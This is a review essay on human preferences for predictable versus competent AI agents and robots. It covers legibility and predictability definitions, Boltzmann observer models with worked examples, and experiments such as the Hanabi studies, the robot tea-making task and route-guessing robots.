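# Predictability versus competence: what people reward in the behaviour of AI agents

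## The question, the terms and the possible explanations

In 2021 Siu, Peña and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory had 29 people play Hanabi, a cooperative card game, with two AI partners. One followed rules that a programmer had written, and the other had learned the game through training. Scores with the two partners did not differ significantly, but the players clearly preferred the rule-based one (*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*).

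An AI agent is a program or robot that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. Its designers usually judge it by how well it reaches that goal, but the people who work beside it also seem to care whether they can predict what it will do. In several experiments, people favoured a predictable agent over a less predictable one that was faster or just as successful. The reason is unsettled. People may like to know what is coming, or they may take predictability as a sign that they are safe. They may also work better with a partner they can anticipate. Some of the preference may come from how researchers ask about it.

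### The terms

Suppose two people are carrying a sofa through a flat, and the one in front is the agent. *Predictability* is how well a person who knows an agent's goal can say in advance what it will do. If the person at the back knows the sofa is going to the bedroom, they can tell which way a predictable agent will turn at the door. *Legibility* is how quickly a person who does not know the goal can infer it from the agent's first actions. If the agent is legible, the person at the back can work out which room it is heading for from its first two steps. *Competence* is how well the agent achieves the task by a stated measure such as score, time or accuracy, for instance how fast it moves furniture alone. *Team performance* is how well the two do together, measured here by the minutes taken and the dents in the wall. *Controllability* is how far a person can set or change what the agent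 does. A controllable agent stops when the person at the back shouts.

A strong, quick helper who turns corners without warning is competent but bad for the team. A helper can also be predictable but impossible to control, for example by always walking the same route at the same pace and ignoring every shout.

Predictability and legibility are the easiest pair to confuse. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) distinguishes them by what an observer infers. Predictability involves inferring the action from a known goal, while legibility involves inferring the goal from an observed action. In the paper's handwriting example, people write a diary in their quick everyday hand, as their friends would expect, but write more carefully when somebody else has to read the page.

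The usual example in robotics, which also appears in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025), is an arm reaching for one of two adjacent targets. A straight reach is efficient, and it is predictable because anyone who knows the target expects it, but for most of the way the arm could be heading for either target. A path that bends early away from the wrong target is more legible because it shows sooner where the arm is going, but it is longer, takes more time and looks odder. An experiment in which people like a robot's roundabout movement may therefore be evidence about legibility and have little to do with predictability. However, Dragan and Srinivasa found that motion which strays too far from what people expect confuses them and makes them less confident about what the robot is doing.

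The overlap between efficiency and predictability also depends on observers expecting the efficient path. A robot that goes through a gap nobody else had noticed is efficient but surprising, which is closer to what people complain about in very capable game-playing partners.

Controllability has its own literature, mostly under the name "directability". Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, argued that users should be able to see what automation is doing and will do next, and to redirect it. A report from the National Academies treats these two requirements separately, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), an international standard, lists AI controllability and AI predictability as separate entries in its contents. In practice, controlling an agent can also make it more predictable. An operator who forbids an agent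 to enter a room also knows something about where it will go. An experiment that gives people a control and finds that they like the agent better has therefore probably changed both its controllability and its predictability.

Other authors use "predictability" for different things, and their findings do not transfer automatically:

- Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, stay close to the definition above. They measure how well observers who know the goal and have seen the first few actions can foresee the rest of the plan. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) similarly counts a plan as more predictable when its beginning leaves fewer possible endings.
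- *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is about foreseeing whether a system will succeed, whatever its individual actions. It imagines six self-driving systems with the same average performance of 62.5%. One fails in a simple pattern as roads get more winding, and another fails in no pattern that is easy to model.
- Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use the word for calibrated confidence, meaning that an agent which reports 80% confidence should succeed 80% of the time.
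- In the 2021 Hanabi study the questionnaire item that stood for predictability asked which agent was more reliable. A player could answer that with the partner's skill in mind.

### Cost to the agent and cost to the team

A claim that people accept worse performance in exchange for predictability can mean that the agent works less efficiently alone, or that the person and the agent together get a worse result. Someone helping to carry a sofa moves more slowly if they pause before every doorway, but the sofa may still arrive sooner. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) found signs of this with a physical robot, whose predictable and legible motion improved performance on a shared task as well as people's trust and comfort.

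Making an agent more accurate can also make its team perform worse. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which online workers sorted objects into defective and not defective with advice from an AI called Marvin, which was right 80% of the time. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting good advice and lost 16 cents for accepting bad advice. If they distrusted the advice, they could have the right answer computed instead, for no pay. Marvin's errors followed a rule, such as sometimes failing on blue squares, so workers could learn when to overrule it. Halfway through 150 rounds, the researchers raised its accuracy to 85%. When the update introduced new mistakes, teams did worse than those that kept the old version, because workers had to learn a new pattern of errors. When it introduced none, teams did better.

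The payoffs explain why. A worker who knew exactly when Marvin erred would average 3.2 cents a round before the update and 3.4 cents after it. That is a gain of 15 cents over the remaining 75 rounds, which is less than the 16 cents lost by accepting one of Marvin's errors.

A team can also lose some of the benefit of a partner's skill for reasons unrelated to how well the partner plays. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), a human expert secretly controlled what participants took to be an AI teammate. These teams still did worse than human-only teams, though the difference was not significant on the easy tasks.

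It is easy to understand why people would accept a less efficient agent for the sake of predictability if the team makes up the loss. It is stranger to accept a worse team result, but there are hints that people do. One Hanabi player scored 70 points over three games with the learned partner and 35 with the rule-based one, yet gave the strongest possible preference for the rule-based partner. Luck may explain part of that gap, since the researchers did not give both partners the same decks. This is only one player, but a study that reported only the agents' own skill would not have revealed the case.

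### Three meanings of "reward"

In the loosest sense, people reward an agent when they give it a good rating. Rating an agent usually has no consequences for the rater. Choosing it as a partner is a stronger form of reward, at least if the chooser then has to work with it and live with the result. "Reward" is also a technical term for a training signal. In reinforcement learning, as MIT Lincoln Laboratory explains in its account of the Hanabi study, a program tries out situations repeatedly to discover which actions bring the most numerical "reward". That number may be a game score, or engineers may derive it from human judgments. In preference-based training, engineers train a system on people's choices between examples of its behaviour.

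Applying a finding about one of these meanings to another requires evidence. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people carried out irreversible and privacy-sensitive requests from a visibly faulty home robot, even though they rated it less reliable and less trustworthy. The ratings alone would have led the researchers to predict the wrong behaviour.

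Statements and choices can also carry different information about the same person. For *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), an experiment on choices under risk, researchers compared AI agents that learned a participant's preferences from statements with agents that learned them from past choices. Participants who departed furthest from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, seemed to benefit most when the agent learned from their choices. A design in *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) collects ratings and choices side by side. One assistant gets every detail of, say, a grocery order right but carries out a task where the user wanted only suggestions. The other misses a few details and intervenes exactly as far as the user likes. Participants pick one and rate both. (A vote for the less complete assistant would be a vote for respecting the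 user's limits, which is nearer to controllability than to predictability.)

Reinforcement learning needs far more trials than people can sit through, which makes human feedback hard to use as a training signal. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) looked for measurable traits that correlated with being liked and might later stand in for that feedback. Their study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, had 241 people play Hanabi with various AI partners. The final game score predicted preference less well than measures such as the diversity of the agent's actions. If engineers train agents on such measures, it will matter why people liked those traits.

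### Four explanations

On the *terminal value* view, people want predictability for its own sake. They like being able to follow what is going on and dislike being surprised. The view is simple, and it fits cases where people stick with the predictable agent despite having nothing obvious to gain. It fits less well with tasks where people want to be surprised. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* observes that original, unpredictable output is one reason people use AI. Its example is a marketing speech, which should be freshly worded even though its buyers want to know beforehand that it will work. So a terminal preference for predictability, if there is one, probably covers only some kinds of behaviour.

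The *safety-proxy* explanation is that people take predictability as a sign that harm is unlikely or that somebody can stop it in time. Engineers in dangerous industries reason similarly. Rabanser and colleagues, who draw on aviation and nuclear power, consider rare failures that nobody can foresee worse than failures of a kind that people expect. Earlier studies cited in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) also offer some support, having found that legible motion can raise perceived safety, comfort and trust. Perceived safety can differ from actual safety, however. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that predictable behaviour can coexist with harmful contact, as when a robot arm strikes the same spot with the same force every minute. Predictability is therefore a useful but fallible sign of safety, and people may go on trusting it in situations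 where it no longer indicates that they are safe.

According to the *coordination* explanation, joint work goes better when each party can anticipate the other. In its classic statement, *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) list mutual predictability among the basic requirements of joint activity. They argue that people doing tightly linked work can plan their own actions only when they can accurately predict what the others will do. For example, a driver rushing someone to hospital stops following the usual rules of the road and turns on the emergency blinkers to warn others to stop relying on those rules. Fisac and colleagues tested a related idea with robots whose first actions made the rest of the plan easy to guess. These robots did better than a conventional efficiency-based planner on both objective and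 subjective measures of collaboration.

Leaving coordination out of the possible explanations would distort the comparison. Suppose people choose a slower robot that they can anticipate, and the pair finishes sooner. An analyst who considered only terminal value, safety and question wording would probably conclude that these people value predictability over competence, even though they chose the option that got the work done. If predictability improves the joint result, preferring it is a preference for competence, measured on the team. The two conflict only where the team's result is equal or worse with the predictable agent.

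According to the *elicitation* explanation, the way of collecting judgments produces the preference. The wording may encourage it, since "Did the robot behave as you expected?" comes close to asking for a good mark for predictability. Timing can matter, since people asked after ten minutes have not yet learned an agent's habits. The stakes can matter too, because people can express annoyance in a questionnaire without consequences. What the judge sees can also have an effect, for example when an odd movement is visible but the time it saved is not. People may sincerely dislike a surprising agent while filling in the form and still choose it the next morning when they have a deadline.

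### Five tests

The explanations predict different results when circumstances change. The table shows what each predicts, assuming no other explanation applies.

| Change in circumstances | Terminal value | Safety proxy | Coordination | Elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance and risk are equal, and the person knows it | Preference remains | Preference disappears | Preference disappears if the team's result and the person's effort are equal | Preference appears under some questions and not others |
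| Stakes rise | No particular growth; a better result may now outweigh it | Preference grows with the possible harm | Preference grows if a failed joint action costs more | Preference weakens if it came from judgments that cost nothing |
| The person no longer has to act together with the agent | Preference remains | Preference remains while the agent could still cause harm | Preference disappears | No change if the question stays the same |
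| The question or its timing changes | Preference is stable | Stable, unless the new question brings danger to mind | Stable, if the joint task is the same | Preference shifts and may reverse |
| Experience grows | Preference remains for whatever is still surprising | Preference fades with a harmless record and returns after an accident | Preference fades as the person learns the agent's habits | Early and late judgments differ as novelty wears off |

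In principle, the cleanest test compares two agents with equal performance and risk, but this is harder to arrange than it looks. Two agents can produce the same score while one tires the person by requiring constant checking, which is a good reason to prefer the other. The person must also believe that the risks are equal, and an experimenter's assurance may not convince them.

Raising the stakes does little to distinguish the safety explanation from the coordination explanation. Pagliarani and colleagues advise designers to favour predictable motion when a robot is very uncertain about what the person will do, and speed when uncertainty and distance allow. This advice is consistent with both explanations. Removing the joint task distinguishes them better, because someone who is only standing near a robot has no actions to coordinate with it but can still get hurt.

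Experience is the hardest test to interpret because it changes predictability itself. Klein and colleagues note that skilled teams become mutually predictable after working together for a long time, and the workers in the Marvin experiment did gradually learn the new errors. A surprising agent can therefore become predictable without changing its behaviour, and a preference that fades over the same period is consistent with nearly every column of the table. Agents that adapt to their users make this harder, because the habits a person has just learned may already have changed. To interpret a change in preference, researchers would have to retest how well people can predict the agent's actions each time they ask how much people like it.

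## Mathematical models of predictable and legible behaviour

To calculate how predictable a robot is, researchers need a model of the person watching it. The standard model comes from *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013). Its main assumption comes from psychology, where experiments suggest that people expect others to pursue their goals reasonably efficiently. Even infants show surprise when an action makes no sense given its goal.

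### The observer model

Give every possible plan a cost, such as its length or the time it takes. An observer who expected perfect efficiency would be certain of the cheapest plan and astonished by a path one centimetre longer. Real people are more tolerant, so the model treats every plan as possible but makes costly plans exponentially less likely. In the notation of Fisac and colleagues, the probability that the observer gives to a plan $a$, knowing the start $S$ and the goal $G$, is

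$$P(a \mid S, G) = \frac{e^{-\beta c(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-\beta c(a')}}$$

where $c(a)$ is the cost of the plan and the sum runs over all plans that reach the goal. This is the Boltzmann rule, which cognitive scientists know as the Luce-Shepard choice rule.

The *rationality coefficient* $\beta$ sets how strongly the observer expects the agent to act efficiently. At zero, the observer thinks every plan is equally likely. As $\beta$ grows, the probability of the most efficient plan approaches 1. With a coefficient of 1, each extra unit of cost multiplies a plan's probability by about 0.37. The right coefficient therefore depends on the unit, and one that suits distances in metres is a hundred times too large for the same distances in centimetres. Fisac and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1 before their experiment. They expect lower values for harder tasks and note that researchers can estimate the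 coefficient from people's guesses.

The predictability of a plan is this probability. For motion, Pagliarani and colleagues take its logarithm and divide by the number of steps, so that a long movement does not score badly just for being long.

If the robot and the observer use the same cost function, the most efficient plan is also the most predictable one before the robot moves. Predictability and efficiency conflict when the observer has already watched part of the plan, or when the observer's model of the task differs from the robot's.

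### Two adjacent targets

Legibility depends on how probable the observer finds a goal $G$ after seeing a movement $\xi$. Bayes' rule gives this probability:

$$P(G \mid \xi) \propto P(\xi \mid G)\,P(G)$$

Here $P(G)$ is how likely the observer thought the goal beforehand, and $P(\xi \mid G)$ is high if the movement would be an efficient way to begin going there. An exact calculation would have to add up every way of finishing the movement. Dragan and Srinivasa approximate it by counting only the cheapest finish. If all goals seemed equally likely at first, the result is

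$$P(G \mid \xi) = \frac{e^{V_G(S) - V_G(Q)}}{\sum_{G'} e^{V_{G'}(S) - V_{G'}(Q)}}$$

where $Q$ is the robot's current position and $V_G$ is the lowest cost of reaching $G$ from a given point. The cost already spent drops out because it is the same for every goal. What matters is progress: the goal that the robot has come closest to reaching, compared with where it started, is the most probable.

For example, suppose a robot hand starts 10 units from a shelf. One cup is on the shelf 2 units to the left of the point straight ahead and another is 2 units to the right, so each is about 10.2 units from the hand. The hand is reaching for the right-hand cup, the cost function is distance, and the coefficient is 1.

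Halfway along a straight reach, the hand is 5.1 units from the right-hand cup and 5.8 from the left-hand one, and the observer gives the right-hand cup a probability of 68%. Suppose the hand instead swings out to a point 3 units to the right before it turns towards the cup. Halfway to the shelf, it is still 5.1 units from the right-hand cup but 7.1 from the other, and the probability rises to 88%. The detour makes the path about 7% longer, and an observer who already knew the target would consider it only about half as likely as the straight path.

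To score a whole movement, Dragan and Srinivasa average the probability of the true goal $G^*$ over time, with more weight on the early part:

$$\text{legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int_0^T P(G^* \mid \xi_{0 \to t})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\, dt}, \qquad f(t) = T - t$$

$T$ is the duration of the movement. With this weighting, the first half of the movement counts for three quarters of the score. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) still uses the formula with the same weights, and with path length as the cost.

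How much the robot should bend its path depends on the scene. The bend must be more exaggerated when the targets are closer together. If the robot is heading for the middle of three targets in a row, the straight path is already the most legible, because any bend would suggest one of the others.

The formula can also reward absurd paths, because in a scene with two targets, bending further away from the wrong one always raises the score. The model assumes that the observer must choose among the listed goals, whereas a real observer may decide that the robot is broken or doing something else. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, therefore cap the path's cost at a level beyond which they no longer trust the model.

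Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, found a similar trade-off in plans made of separate actions. When they measured legibility on several standard planning problems, it generally came at the expense of efficiency, and they needed an extra term to balance the two. Some problems left more room for legible plans than others.

### Guessing the rest of a plan

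People who work with a robot often know its goal but not the order of its actions. If a household robot picks up a knife, legibility helps the cook infer that it will slice vegetables, but the cook may also need to know which vegetable comes next.

The measure that Fisac and colleagues use for this, *t-predictability*, is the probability of guessing all the remaining actions correctly after seeing the first $t$:

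$$P_t(a) = P(a_{t+1}, \ldots, a_T \mid S, G, a_1, \ldots, a_t) = \frac{e^{-\beta c(r)}}{\sum_{r'} e^{-\beta c(r')}}$$

Here $r$ is the remainder that the robot will carry out, and the sum runs over every remainder that is still possible. If $t$ is zero, this is ordinary predictability. The cost of the actions already taken cancels out, so the result depends only on the remainders.

In one example, a robot has to visit five numbered targets. The shortest route starts at target 5, which makes target 4 an obvious next stop but leaves the order of the other three unclear. If the robot starts at target 1 instead, most people will expect 2, 3, 4 and 5 to follow. A planner that maximises t-predictability therefore chooses the beginning and end of the plan together, so that people who see the beginning can easily predict the end.

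A smaller example shows how much this can help. Suppose a robot is cleaning a house, and a person has to clear the floor of each room before it arrives. Plans are measured in minutes, and the coefficient is 1. The robot can start in the kitchen or the attic, and either room takes 3 minutes. After the kitchen, it can clean the other rooms in one of two orders, which take 7 and 7.2 minutes. After the attic, the two orders take 8 and 11 minutes. The robot always chooses the shorter order, so the kitchen plan takes 10 minutes and the attic plan takes 11.

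After watching the robot clean the kitchen, the person guesses the rest correctly with probability

$$\frac{e^{-7}}{e^{-7} + e^{-7.2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.2}} \approx 0.55$$

After the attic, the probability is

$$\frac{e^{-8}}{e^{-8} + e^{-11}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-3}} \approx 0.95$$

If a wrong guess delays the team by $L$ minutes on top of the robot's own time, the expected total is $10 + 0.45L$ minutes for the kitchen plan and $11 + 0.05L$ minutes for the attic plan. The two are equal when $L$ is about 2.5. When $L$ is larger, the less efficient attic plan is better for the team.

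| | Kitchen first | Attic first |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's own time (minutes) | 10 | 11 |
| Chance of guessing the whole plan before the start | 45% | 17% |
| Chance of guessing the rest after the first room | 55% | 95% |
| Expected team time if a wrong guess costs 1 minute | 10.45 | 11.05 |
| Expected team time if a wrong guess costs 5 minutes | 12.25 | 11.24 |

The second row assumes that these four plans are the only ones. The kitchen plan is more predictable than the other plan before the robot starts, but much less predictable after one room. A plan's predictability therefore depends on when the person has to guess.

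The result also depends on the coefficient. At 10, observers notice the difference between 7 and 7.2 minutes often enough to guess the kitchen plan correctly 88% of the time, so the attic plan saves time overall only if a wrong guess wastes more than 8 minutes. At 0.1, they guess little better than chance after either room, and the threshold rises to about 14 minutes. The attic plan is most useful for people between these extremes, who would notice a three-minute difference between the two orders but not a twelve-second one.

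The same idea applies to continuous movement. Fisac and colleagues work out that a robot choosing between two passages should take the narrower one, because there are fewer sensible ways through it, so an observer can predict the path more accurately.

However, because past costs cancel out, a bizarre opening that wasted half an hour would have the same t-predictability as the attic if it left the same remainders. This matters to people who watch from the beginning. In an online experiment, the model's probabilities correlated at 0.87 with participants' actual accuracy, but some participants were frustrated by the odd first moves of a robot that planned for an observer who had already seen two moves. Fisac and colleagues suggest optimising a weighted mix of t-predictability at several values of $t$.

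### When the observer has a different idea of the task

So far the robot and the observer have agreed about which actions are possible and what they cost. *Explicability* concerns cases where they may not. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, define it as how close a plan comes to what the observer expects, given a known goal. In their example, a robot on a grid could go straight to its goal, but its protruding arm might hit the wall, so it takes a detour. An observer who has not thought about the arm would find this sensible detour inexplicable.

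One way to measure explicability is by the distance between the robot's plan and the nearest plan that would make sense under the observer's idea of the task. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, a greater distance means a lower explicability score. The distance may be a difference in cost or in the actions used. *Explicablility as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016) proposes that a planner look for a plan that keeps both this distance and the robot's own cost low. A robot that can communicate can also explain the arm, which changes the observer's expectations and lets the robot keep its plan.

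An explicable plan can still be unpredictable. Both orders of cleaning after the kitchen are reasonable, so the person cannot tell which one the robot will follow. A plan can also be predictable without being explicable, since a robot may begin in a way nobody would have expected but that leaves only one way to finish.

*A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) describes the difference in terms of the observer's beliefs. The observer considers several models of the robot and allows that none of them may be right. Behaviour is explicable if at least one of the models could account for it, even the wrong one. It is legible only if the observer comes to believe the true one. The two-target model doesn't include the possibility that every model is wrong, so it can't explain why people think a robot is broken when it bends its path too far.

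Measures of interpretability serve different purposes. According to *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI* (2021), a person who knows an agent's objectives and can anticipate its behaviour can plan around that behaviour or even exploit it, while explicable behaviour spares the person disruptive surprises during collaboration. Showing people a strange plan whose remaining steps are easy to predict could help an experiment separate a dislike of surprise from the practical benefit of knowing what comes next.

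Explicability is harder to calculate for tasks than for simple movements. Most people plausibly expect a hand to take a short path, but they may have very different ideas about how to clean a house. Researchers have tried to learn these expectations from human feedback. Chakraborti and colleagues doubt that a model learned from a crowd will fit an individual user. For legibility, too, Persiani and Hellström argue that the robot must judge its plan by the observer's model of the robot, which may be wrong, rather than by its own model of the task.

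### How robots now generate such motion

Dragan and Srinivasa's planner started with the straight path and adjusted it in small steps, each of which raised the legibility score. These adjustments produced the exaggerated curve, which no one had programmed in. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) traces the later shift from cost functions that engineers wrote by hand to programs that learn legible motion from data. Several recent programs are diffusion models, which learn from examples to turn random noise into a path step by step.

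The model in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* produces motion at a legibility level that the user sets, from −1 (most ambiguous) through 0 (predictable) to 1 (most legible). It uses a simplified observer model in which the probability of a goal depends only on the hand's position, not its movement. In simulation, the robot always reached the right block, even at the highest legibility setting.

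In *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026) aim to make a robot's movement legible only when this is needed. Their program checks whether another target lies inside an ellipse around the region between the robot and its goal. If so, it generates a legible path, and otherwise an efficient one. They compared it with a standard diffusion model and with Legibility Diffuser, a program that always steers away from the wrong target. They measured efficiency as the inverse of path length, rescaled against the training examples. When a robot arm had to reach for one of two blocks and the scene was ambiguous, the standard model scored 0.67 on efficiency, the new program 0.43 and Legibility Diffuser 0.13. The order was reversed for separation from the wrong block, where Legibility Diffuser scored 0.89, the new program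 0.70 and the standard model 0.52. When the scene was not ambiguous, the new program was the most efficient, at 0.80.

All three programs reached the target in more than 98% of attempts. Legibility therefore greatly reduced competence as measured by path length, but barely reduced it as measured by success rate. The researchers also ran their program on a physical arm, but they have not yet tested whether people interpret its movements correctly.

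Other recent work changes what the robot conveys, or to whom. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, the robot helps a person steer and has no goal of its own, so it moves to show its estimate of what the person wants and its confidence in that estimate. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) covers motion for several observers at once, including motion that is deliberately hard to read.

### What the models cannot show

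The calculations are only as good as the costs they assume. Dragan and Srinivasa asked five people how they expected HERB, a two-armed robot, to reach for one of two objects, and got five different answers. One thought its large hand would have to go around the other object, and another expected the robot to move one joint at a time.

Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, tested ten formulas for scoring legibility against people's guesses. They showed 640 online participants parts of eight recorded robot movements and asked which of three objects the robot would pick up. The correlations between the formulas' scores and the share of correct guesses were mostly around 0.5 in magnitude, and some were negative. In a second test with simulated videos, Dragan's formula wrongly rated a straight movement as more legible than a curved one. That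 test used only two movements, so it is weak evidence against the formula in general. It also showed that people's guesses depended on their viewing angle, which most of the formulas do not include.

Pagliarani and colleagues propose to estimate people's expectations instead of assuming a cost function. Researchers would collect movements that people choose or endorse for a task, fit a probability distribution to them, and lower the probability of movements that people interrupt or correct. Pagliarani and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates remain proxies. People may also stop a movement that they expected but did not like. The estimate would then mix predictability with approval, so it could not be used to test whether people approve of predictability.

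Even with a perfect observer model, engineers would learn only how to make a robot predictable and what they would have to give up to do so. In the cleaning example, the value of predictability comes exactly from the wrong guesses it prevents, as in the coordination explanation. The analyst has to set the penalty for a wrong guess. If a wrong guess could put the person in the robot's way, that penalty also includes the expected harm, so the calculation does not separate coordination from safety either.

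A preference that goes beyond the result might show up when people knowingly choose a slower plan. Suppose a wrong guess delays the team by one minute. The attic plan then takes 0.6 minutes longer on average. If people knew this and still chose it, they would be giving up time for something else, such as a feeling of safety or freedom from surprise.

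## Experiments with robots working beside people

In the cleaning example, the time lost to a wrong guess was an assumption. Researchers can measure that time by giving a person and a robot a job in which the person has to act on a guess about what the robot will do next.

### Making tea with a robot

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015), 18 people filled tea orders with a two-armed robot. For each order, the robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the person had to work out which one and fetch the matching ingredients from colour-coded bins. Each round had four orders. Participants knew that the robot would take the two front cups before the two at the back, so they only had to guess on the first and third orders. The front cups stood far apart, which made the first guess easy. The back cups were closer together and further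 from the robot, and the researchers based their main comparison on the third order, when the robot first reached for one of them.

Each person did the task three times, and the robot moved differently each time. Its predictable motion reached straight for the cup, while its legible motion swung out to one side. Its "functional" motion came from a standard planner that searches at random for any path without collisions. These paths often looked erratic, and the researchers chose the least legible of a small set. They also made every movement take the same amount of time, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would accept a slower robot for the sake of legibility.

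The researchers timed how long each person took to name the right cup or reach for the right ingredients. People were slowest with functional motion and fastest with legible motion, taking 33% less time than with predictable motion. Seventeen of the 18 people were faster with legible motion than with predictable motion. When the cups were far apart, legible and predictable motion worked equally well, because a straight reach was already clear enough.

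Much of this advantage was gone by the time the tea order was finished. The average time for the whole order did not differ significantly between legible and predictable motion (p = 0.27). In the videos, some people guessed early but then hesitated and looked back at the robot to check. Still, 15 of the 18 participants finished sooner with legible motion. If the two kinds of motion were equally fast, a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time, so legible motion probably saved the team a little time.

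At the end, participants said which version they had been fastest with, which was easiest and which they preferred. Their combined answers significantly favoured legible over predictable motion. On the preference question, 12 chose legible motion and one chose functional motion, which leaves five for predictable motion. A 12 to 5 split is weak evidence by itself, since chance would produce one at least as uneven about one time in seven. Legible motion also tended to be rated higher than predictable motion for fluency and trust, but the differences were not significant. Functional motion did worst on every scale.

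Participants seem to have cared more about finding out the robot's goal in time to do their own part than about whether it moved as they expected, since they did not prefer the predictable motion. This fits the coordination explanation. They felt equally safe with both motions, so a feeling of safety does not explain their choice. Even with functional motion, they kept working while the arm moved and mainly complained that the robot was hard to coordinate with. One called out "Wait for me!" as she hurried to catch up. However, Dragan and colleagues suspect that the laboratory setting made people trust the robot too much.

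The results also cast doubt on questionnaires about predictability. Participants tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable than the one designed to be predictable, and their ratings of legibility and predictability correlated at 0.91. Some called the straight reach "inefficient" or said, wrongly, that it had started towards the other cup. To find out why, the researchers asked 16 people online to imagine how the robot would move and then watch videos of both motions. These people did not have to guess which cup the robot would reach for, and about 70% of the time they picked the predictable motion as the one they had expected. Dragan and colleagues conclude that people who have to coordinate with a robot come to believe they expected whichever motion made coordination easier. A high predictability rating after a shared task may therefore mostly reflect how easy the robot was to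 work with.

### Guessing where a robot will go next

In two experiments by Fisac and colleagues, participants knew the robot's goal and had to guess the order of its actions. The online experiment used answers from 200 people, after excluding 42 who failed attention checks. Participants watched three robots that each had to visit five or six targets. One took the shortest route. The other two followed routes whose remaining stops were meant to be easy to guess after one or two moves. Each participant saw the same number of opening moves every time, then clicked on the remaining targets in the order they expected the robot to visit them.

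| Moves seen before guessing | Robot that people predicted best | Robot that people preferred while playing |
|---|---|---|
| None | Shortest route | Shortest route |
| One | Planned to be clear after one move | Planned to be clear after one move |
| Two | Planned to be clear after two moves, but not significantly ahead of the one planned for one | Either of the other two over the shortest route, with no significant difference between them |

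The robots took the same routes for all three groups, so the differences in their responses came from when people had to guess. People who saw no moves often described the shortest-route robot as "efficient" and "logical". Among those who saw one or two moves, one person compared it to "a dysfunctional computer". Another participant suspected it might be the most efficient of the three robots but still found it frustrating.

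This is good evidence that people's opinion of a robot depends on whether they can predict it when they need to. It is weaker evidence that they value predictability for its own sake, because guessing was the whole task and participants earned a bonus for doing it well, so the robot they could predict also earned them the most. The researchers had also chosen layouts in which they expected planning for the observer to have a large benefit.

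The group that saw two moves comes closest to separating a dislike of surprise from the practical value of being able to predict the robot. The robot whose plan was designed for this group started strangely but was then easy to follow. People in the group tended to guess better with it than with the robot whose plan was designed for one move, but did not like it better. Some called it "easy to predict", while others found it "misleading" or complained about its "weird starting points". A dislike of odd behaviour may have cancelled out a small practical advantage. But that advantage was uncertain, and people may also have taken the strange start as a sign that the robot was bad at its job.

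For the second experiment, 14 people came to a laboratory in Berkeley and went on a "secret mission" with two robots. One robot drove itself to five power sources projected on the floor and switched them off. The last three were guarded by sensors, and the participant had to steer a small ball-shaped robot to each sensor and jam it before the larger robot got there. A participant who wrongly guessed the larger robot's order could arrive too late, which ended the trial in capture.

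Each person completed four trials with a robot that took the shortest route and four with one that planned its route to make its order clear after the first move. The researchers balanced layouts that had favoured each robot, which made the test fairer than the online one. Participants predicted the second robot's order more accurately and completed significantly more missions with it. Twelve of the 14 preferred to work with it, and on average they rated it 0.87 points higher.

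The team did better with the preferred robot even though it took a longer route, so these people did not sacrifice team performance for predictability. The result depends on how the researchers defined success. They counted completed missions without penalizing the extra distance, and a single wrong guess could ruin a trial. If wrong guesses had done little harm, the shortest route might have been better for the team, as in the cleaning example. The experiment does not show which robot people would have preferred in that case.

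### Larger studies and cluttered tables

Later experiments have involved more people, but they mostly test whether people can read a robot's movements. *Legibot* (Amirian, Abrini and Chetouani, 2024) showed 132 people videos of a simulated robot delivering orders in a restaurant and had them say which customer it was approaching. Those who saw a legible path were right significantly more often during the first half of the journey, but by the third quarter the difference was no longer significant. The researchers did not ask which robot people preferred, and the viewers had no other task to do while watching. The researchers also leave open how much efficiency a robot should give up for legibility, and warn that their method can make it zigzag.

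Legible motion may help less on cluttered tables than on the tidy ones used in laboratories. *Through the Clutter* (Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 40 people and two Baxter robots that compared five objects in a row with 20 objects crowded together. The researchers stopped the robot partway through each reach and asked people what it was going to pick up. With both legible planners tested, people's guesses were much further from the right object on the crowded table. A planner that steered away from the other objects helped, but people remained uncertain early in the movement.

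Many of these participants asked for smoother movements and straight lines. In the tea experiment, a straight reach had left people guessing for longer, so people may ask for natural-looking motion without realising that it makes their job harder. However, Schmidt-Wolf and colleagues did not test movement on a crowded table, where straight lines might work better. Many participants also disliked the sudden stops, which the researchers had introduced to ask their questions.

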